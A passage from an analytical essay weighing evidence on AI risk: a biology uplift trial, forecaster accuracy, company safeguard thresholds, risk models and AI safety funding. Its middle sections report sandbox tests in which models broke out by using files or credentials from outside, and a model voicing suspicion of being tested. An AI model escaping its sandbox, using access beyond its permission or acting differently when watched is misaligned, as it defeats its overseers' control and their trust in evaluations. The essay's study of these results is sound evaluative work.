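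Four of the people with AI (5.2%) finished all three tasks, as did five of those without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without it, but chance could explain that difference. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

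The trial had less statistical power than planned. It was designed for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore isn't proof that AI doesn't help novices.

The trial is more informative about the absolute gain. Four of 77 novices succeeded with AI and five of 76 with only the internet, so a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably enabled fewer than one in ten novices to do something in eight weeks that they could not have done with the internet alone.

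The trial leaves many questions unanswered. The organizers supplied the materials and equipment, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. A real attacker would have to get the supplies and complete the full process, but could also take longer than eight weeks. Many volunteers used AI poorly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial also tested only novices, and an experienced biologist may gain more from AI because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

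The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. AI companies benefit from a reassuring result, but the researchers registered their main measure before the work began, which made it hard to choose a convenient one afterwards.

### What forecasters got wrong

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions of 77 forecasters, made before the results were known.

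| | Finish all three tasks with the internet only | Finish all three with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The survey included only 17 of them, so their result may also be due to chance.

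An earlier panel had made the opposite mistake, underestimating how fast AI would improve. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the panel expected AI to do so only after 2030. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a news article on Wish Pittsburgh. By April 2025, o3 had matched the virologists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

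The panel's two figures are consistent with each other, but that doesn't show that the risk is now 1.5% a year. An overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the capability, so someone who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability must think it has at most a one-in-five chance of arriving in time. Once it had arrived, that person should have raised their estimate to 1.5%.

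When Parry and colleagues surveyed the later group of forecasters, months after o3's result, the group's median for 2028 was again 0.3% rather than rising to 1.5%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups may have differed, or the second may have expected new safeguards to help. The first panel may also have given too much weight to a test score that was still hypothetical. Whatever the reason, 1.5% is a poor estimate of what informed people now believe.

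The laboratory result changed the forecasters' estimates slightly. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size seems about right for a small trial of one kind of attacker. The forecasters had also said that a future trial with 25% success with AI and 5% without would raise their estimate to only 0.7%. They evidently thought that much of the danger depends on things the trial did not measure, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic.

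### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international report on AI safety, write that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Anthropic, one of these companies, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protection because it could not rule out that level of help, according to the model's *System card* (2025).

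When an AI company acts because it "cannot rule out" a danger, it is responding to the worst level of danger the evidence allows rather than the most likely one. The EPA used upper bounds for chemicals in a similar way. A headline that changes "cannot rule out" to "can" reports an upper bound without saying that it is one.

There are good reasons to require safeguards when a company cannot rule out danger. If the rule required proof of danger instead, a company could avoid safeguards by running a trial too small to find anything. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, it has a reason to run a larger one. METR adds that safeguards take months to build, so a company that starts after a trial finds danger will be late. Safeguards may also reduce the risk substantially. The 2025 panel's median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if companies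 also guarded their models against manipulation and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about 90% of the added risk, though this is again opinion about a hypothetical case.

Safety filters can block far more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the rest. It will block about 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. In August it cut those blocks by about 85% but still barred subjects such as virology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting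 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, but to check this, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests each version lets through.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

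Anthropic now uses one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher threshold for help with new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the first threshold but not the second. A reviewer quoting this result should keep the word "treated", because it conveys a cautious assumption.

The second threshold seems to work differently. In June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 fell short of it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", adding that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, that doubt might have been enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic appears to have used its best estimate instead, so the two thresholds may not contain the same margin of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report*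 (2026), published in August, also lists an updated definition of this threshold, which covers new weapons, so anyone comparing the June and November judgments should compare the definitions first.

In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the evidence. Expert teams used the model on difficult scientific problems, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

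The time savings depend on estimates of what people would have done without AI, which the forecasters in the laboratory trial got wrong. Comparing the results with those of a second set of teams working without the model would be more reliable. The low feasibility scores are better evidence because the graders could read the work they scored.

Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. Anthropic could easily address the first objection by publishing the score that would trigger the threshold before it tests its next model. Outsiders could then see whether it had kept to its own rule.

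### From what a model can do to how likely harm is

A threshold is based on what a model can do and doesn't measure the risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to estimate risk from capability. The first step is to choose an attack scenario and estimate four factors without AI: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely they are to succeed at each step, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts then judge how much a model with a given test score would change each factor. Multiplying the factors gives an estimate of the yearly harm with and without AI.

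Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) applies similar reasoning to epidemics started by lone attackers. He assumes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, which a reviewer can check separately.

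The result holds only if the assumption is true. The laboratory trial makes a gain of 10 points unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025, although its tasks differed from making influenza. Righetti also helped run both the trial and the 2025 panel. That is no reason to distrust them, but the three studies are less independent than three separate citations suggest.

Safety margins can easily stack up in a model of this kind. If experts think AI increases the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack by a factor of 1.5 each, the estimated harm is about five times as high. Each increase looks modest, and experts may count the same effect twice. For example, an expert might assume AI attracts more attackers because it makes success more likely, and then raise the chance of success again for the same reason.

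Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor, then simulating the result. This prevents cautious estimates from stacking only if the experts have not already leaned toward caution. They also explore using language models in place of scarce experts, after checking the models' answers against human ones. Like the answers from the 241 models that Kauk questioned, these may mostly repeat published opinion. Estimates can also be too low, because they count the harm from any omitted scenario as zero.

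We can't tell from past events which of Righetti's two figures, 0.15% and 1.0% a year, is closer to the truth. Fifty years without an epidemic of this kind would cast doubt only on rates above about 6% a year. Cyberattacks are a better test of the method because they cause losses every year. If a model predicts that AI will increase those losses tenfold and they barely change, the modelers can find out which factor was wrong, and there is less reason to trust the method's estimates for epidemics.

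Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost, much as American insurers already do for a hypothetical radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. This should help, because people who write a vivid scenario are badly placed to judge how likely it is. But underwriters also have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, and insurers can build a market on guesses, as they did after Katrina with four scientists' hurricane forecasts.

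### Do AI models scheme?

Some claims concern what a model does on its own, such as what researchers call "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the evidence for scheming is weak. They compare it with research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn language, when scientists read too much into a few striking examples. They say studies of scheming also rely on anecdotes, often lack a control condition, and describe a model's output in words that assume humanlike intentions.

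Testing a model across many scenarios shows how often it does something, which anecdotes can't show. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios.

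A count like this still needs a control. Suppose testers reran the same scenarios with one added sentence telling the model to stay inside the sandbox. If the count fell close to zero, the model had probably misread what it was allowed to do. If the count hardly changed, a misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

Neither result would show whether the model had a hidden goal or was just finishing its task by whatever means worked, so "scheming" may be the wrong word. The distinction matters for predicting what the model would do in a different setting, but much less for deciding whether to let it work near a company's passwords, since it may use them in either case. A reviewer can avoid most of the argument by recording the behavior and how often it occurred, and treating the motive as a separate question.

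### How long a finding lasts

A sound finding about AI can go out of date before it is published, unlike a flood record, which stays useful for decades. METR notes that companies released four leading models during the laboratory trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. A reviewer should therefore date each finding by the models tested, then check which models companies have released since.

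A reassuring result about what models can do becomes outdated as they improve. The trial is evidence about mid-2025 models, and nobody should use it to conclude that the models of late 2026 are safe. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030, but the 2025 panel's experience with the virology test is a reason not to rely on such a slow rise. METR's post proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but adding another model to a trial costs little once the volunteers are in place. This plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model that anyone can download and keep.

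Warnings about AI can become outdated when companies add safeguards or change how they train their models. Evidence of a dangerous ability tends to last, because a newer model can usually do whatever an older one could, but the risk may fall if companies add safeguards. Training can change a model's behavior quickly, as the results of Anthropic's sandbox tests for successive models show.

| Model | Assessed in 2026 | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials from outside |
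|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

Quoting 39% in December as the rate for Anthropic's latest model would have overstated that model's rate more than twelvefold. But Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier models did, which Anthropic says makes its conduct in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 never broke out when it suspected a test, and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5, suspicion in about 92% of the scenarios would explain the entire fall. A reviewer should therefore ask how often it broke out when it voiced no suspicion.

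## Judging whether AI risk estimates have misdirected money

Even a greatly overstated estimate of AI risk misdirects no money if those who control the money ignore the estimate or would have spent the same amount anyway. A reviewer who suspects that money was misdirected should find out how much was involved, and then what those who control it would otherwise have done with it.

### The sums

Gifts from foundations are the best documented part of AI safety spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, and its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. More than half of each total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The table also includes figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*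 (2026) and a projection of AI research and development spending from *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which takes it from firms that track investment.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 AI safety funders | – | 566 | 1,850 expected |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
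| AI research and development | – | 250,000 projected | – |

The 2026 total could be a few hundred million dollars too high. Longview Philanthropy's $200 million was a target on a web page it has since removed, and the OpenAI Foundation, listed at $250 million, had not published its AI grants by November. Some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. Some figures include other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for example, puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants at 86%. Coefficient Giving reports what it commits, so money that a group will spend over two or three years can count toward a single year.

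Figures for governments and companies are less complete. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from a group of backers that includes charities and AI companies, and the chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. AI companies mostly don't publish their safety budgets. If they spent even 1% of that $250 billion on safety, that would be $2.5 billion, over four times what the foundations gave in 2025.

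Figures for spending on other problems are just as incomplete. Regulators, universities and civil rights groups all work on present harms from AI, such as biased decisions and fake images, but few budget for this work separately. Longview runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy but doesn't publish how much it gives. Governments spend far more on pandemics than foundations do. NIAID's 2005 biodefense budget was 25 times what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity in 2025.

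### The charge of distraction

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that money, laws and attention are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction a global priority would take effort away from privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. Rules written for a future superintelligence might also be poorly suited to present problems. A limit on openly releasing models might help contain a dangerous system, but could make it harder to keep AI companies transparent and prevent monopolies. They think research on extinction should continue but rank below work on harms that are already happening.

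They also think there is time to wait, because before an AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mines, power plants and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that an AI without robots could still deceive or persuade people into acting for it. In that case, people might have much less warning.

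El Louadi makes the stronger claim that talk of extinction misallocates resources and lets the largest firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety. As evidence of misallocation, he cites the rising cost of AI research. But that money is spent on building AI, and almost none of the spending depends on a fear of extinction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an argument against separate spending on superintelligence risk. The argument assumes that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, which we already have good reasons to reduce. Reducing it would also lower the risk from AI, so there is little need to pay for work on superintelligence. The paper calls this last step open to debate, and it is the weakest one. If work on human frailty removed 30% of the risk, the remaining 70% might still be worth paying to reduce.

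Häggström argues that warnings about extinction need not divert money from AI's present harms, because the pool of money need not be fixed. The warnings might make AI's effects on society seem more important in general and attract new money, some of it for addressing present harms. He cites a 2023 study by Grunewald in which attention and resources for AI ethics rose after that spring's widely publicized warnings. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety showed more support for tackling ethical problems. Häggström, who works mainly on safety, acknowledges that neither is conclusive. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing in 2023, so AI ethics might have gained even more without the warnings.

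Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that these warnings have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Three experiments on concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments on 10,800 people. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ.

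The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. Its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Participants | Change | Probability |
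|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3,000 Americans | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 4,800 Americans | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 3,000 Britons and Americans | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 4,800 Americans | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 3,000 Britons and Americans | −0.42 | 0.051 |
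| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 4,800 Americans | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the rating of impact fell, and the fall narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The last experiment did not reproduce it. Its results imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, which makes a large distraction unlikely. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which could be chance or a small real effect.

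People's ratings of concern don't show how they would divide a budget, because they can rate every danger highly without having to take money from one to give to another. In Friedman's survey, perceived harm had little relation to the spending people wanted. The participants in these experiments were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines, not officials or foundation staff who had worked on AI for years. An experiment in which grant-makers divided a fixed sum between several AI problems, after reading one kind of headline or the other, would be a better test of the charge.

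### What would justify a billion dollars a year

Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing extinction by AI and values each of its eight billion lives at $1 million, a tenth of the usual American figure, because most people are much poorer than Americans. Extinction would then cost $8,000 trillion. By the break-even formula, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of extinction by at least $1 billion ÷ $8,000 trillion, or 1 in 8 million.

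The superforecasters' estimate is equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, so the spending would have to remove only 1/400 of the risk to be justified. If the true risk were ten times lower, the spending would have to remove 1/40 of it. The total spending could therefore be justified even if the estimate were ten times too high.

The break-even reduction compares the spending with doing nothing. Thorstad uses a figure of about $100 for each year of life saved by the best global health programs. At that price, $1 billion would save 10 million years of life, though the programs might not be able to use that much extra money as well. The people alive today have perhaps 40 years left on average, or 320 billion years in all. To do as much good, AI safety spending would have to lower the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in 32,000, which is 250 times the break-even reduction. That is over 60%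 of the risk the superforecasters estimated, but only 8% of the risk the tournament experts estimated. A foundation's choice between AI safety and malaria therefore depends heavily on which group is right.

Overstating a risk can also change what a funder should buy first, even if every option is worth its cost. Suppose $1 billion of research on controlling AI would remove 1% of a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk that AI causes human extinction, and the same amount spent on disease surveillance would remove 10% of a 1-in-50,000 yearly risk of a pandemic that kills everyone. On average, the research would save 80,000 lives a year and the surveillance 16,000, both far above the 1,000 needed to break even. If the AI risk is really 1 in 10,000, the research would save 8,000 lives a year, which is still worth the cost, but the funder should buy the surveillance first.

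The 1% and 10% in that example are invented, and funders have little better evidence to use, because nobody has measured how much a grant reduces the risk. Some safety research may make AI more useful and so speed up its development. If that raised the risk overall, the spending would not be justified, however high the initial risk estimate was.

Economic models of AI risk depend heavily on how much of the risk they assume spending can remove. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, calls underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". It calculates that even if the risk is as low as 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. But that figure assumes the spending eliminates the risk completely, and spending that removed only a hundredth of the risk would be worth far less.

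In the March 2025 draft of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the roughly $85,000 that the economy produces per person in a year. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The paper concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for about ten years.

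That would cost nearly 1.6 years of GDP, but the draft values eliminating the whole removable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. It appears to compare a yearly cost with a benefit for the whole decade. If both cover the decade, the first dollar returns about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The answer could change again if the first few billion dollars did far more good than later ones, which is plausible in such a small field. In the draft, the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar when spending totals one year's GDP.

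### Counting future generations

The calculations so far count only people alive now. Many donors to AI safety also count future generations, and Thorstad objects mainly to how they do this.

His point that removing this century's risk adds only one century's value follows from a short calculation. If every century has the same value *v* and extinction risk *r*, the expected value of later centuries is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing this century's risk raises it to *v*/*r*, a gain of exactly *v*. Harris, who summarizes the argument, notes that halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth no more than halving it from 2% to 1%.

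Thorstad also finds mistakes in published estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk. Some assume that a program today can permanently lower the risk, but for humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century. Others ignore the dangers that would remain after one was removed, or assume a population far larger than demographers expect.

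These objections weaken claims of astronomical value more than they weaken the case for spending. At a risk of 20% a century, if humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five more. At today's population, those five centuries would contain 4 trillion years of life, over 12 times what the people alive now have left. So even in Thorstad's simple model, counting future lives makes preventing extinction more than ten times as valuable.

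Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall very low and stay there, which must happen for reducing it now to have astronomical value: humanity may grow wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and people may settle other planets. He finds none of them convincing, and points out that other planets would offer little protection from a hostile AI. A commenter on the summary objects that he leaves out the reason most people who expect this decline would give, their hope that a well-controlled superintelligence could remove most other dangers. Another commenter considers that idea unproven.

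Defenders also reply that a small chance of a long future is enough, since a 1% chance that survivors would last another 100,000 centuries adds 1,000 centuries to the average. The arithmetic is right, but nearly all the value then depends on that 1% chance, for which there is the least evidence. Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God.

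Governments can avoid the dispute over how much weight to give future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without giving those generations special weight. Governments still need to estimate how well the spending works.

### Who gains from each estimate

An article in The Wire Science suggests that AI companies draw attention to a hypothetical threat because doing so requires less sacrifice than addressing the harm they already cause. *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) argues that when companies warn of existential risks from their own technology, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports such a warning from Meta's chief AI officer, who said people could lose control of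 superintelligence.

Low estimates help a company that wants to avoid regulation. Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the essay calling extinction by AI extremely unlikely, is a vice president at Google, and the essay argues against regulating AI research as tightly as nuclear weapons. Because there are executives on both sides, a reviewer can't use the industry's interests to tell which estimate is right.

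Funders have interests too. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and accounts for about 13% of the giving expected in 2026. A reviewer could check whether it pays for any work that might slow OpenAI down, such as research on licensing or on limits to computing power. Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid such conflicts of interest. When it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets. It estimates that these investments will total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

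### The case for resilience

Some spending is worthwhile across a wide range of AI risk estimates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments could pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do, improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and track dangerous materials.

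These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, much as most of the capabilities GAO examined were useful against both terrorist attacks and natural disasters. Less of the money spent on these measures would therefore be wasted if the AI risk were overstated. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan expect restricting access to advanced models to gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models catch up quickly. They think governments neglect resilience because it requires laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

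The argument for resilience is strongest when the risk is people misusing AI. Patching hospital computers would help less against an AI more capable than the people defending those computers. Kapoor and colleagues also give no figure for current spending on resilience, so their description of it as "most neglected" is hard to check. They are founding a research organization that will work on resilience. Funding for this kind of work is already growing. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants have grown at least fivefold since 2024, and in June the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing over $130 million for a program that includes defenses against biological and cyber attacks.

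### Has the money moved?

There is little sign that AI safety has taken money from work on AI's present harms. The largest AI safety funders spend the rest of their money mostly on causes such as global health and animal welfare. If they lost interest in extinction risk, they would probably move the money to those causes before funding research on biased algorithms. AI safety might still take legislation and political attention away from present harms, but neither side has measured how much time legislators spend on each subject.

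Global health is more likely to have lost funding to AI. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) suggested that AI was squeezing global health funding among funders linked to effective altruism, but it relied on a rough estimate for 2025, and later data changed some of its conclusions. Coefficient Giving's figures suggest otherwise. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving rose by over 50% in 2025. The total passed $1 billion, so the increase was at least $330 million. AI safety and biosecurity account for $218 million of the increase, so its other giving seems to have grown too, though that growth may include AI policy. In December 2025 it also increased its support for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, setting aside $175 million for 2026.

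As with NIAID's biodefense budget, growth elsewhere doesn't show what global health would have received without AI. A foundation can raise its giving this year, but its donors' fortune is limited, and a dollar spent on AI now can't be spent on malaria later. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time. That makes some diversion from their other causes more likely than if new donors had supplied the money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits it more than money does, so AI safety may be competing for skilled people as well.

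Money could also be misdirected the other way, if investors and governments underestimate the risk. For every dollar the 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025, the projection has about $440 going into AI development. That ratio alone doesn't prove that AI safety is underfunded, because it leaves out the companies' own safety work and a bigger safety budget might achieve little. But if the higher risk estimates are right and safety work is even modestly effective, the largest misallocation is probably between AI development and safety, rather than between AI safety and other good causes.
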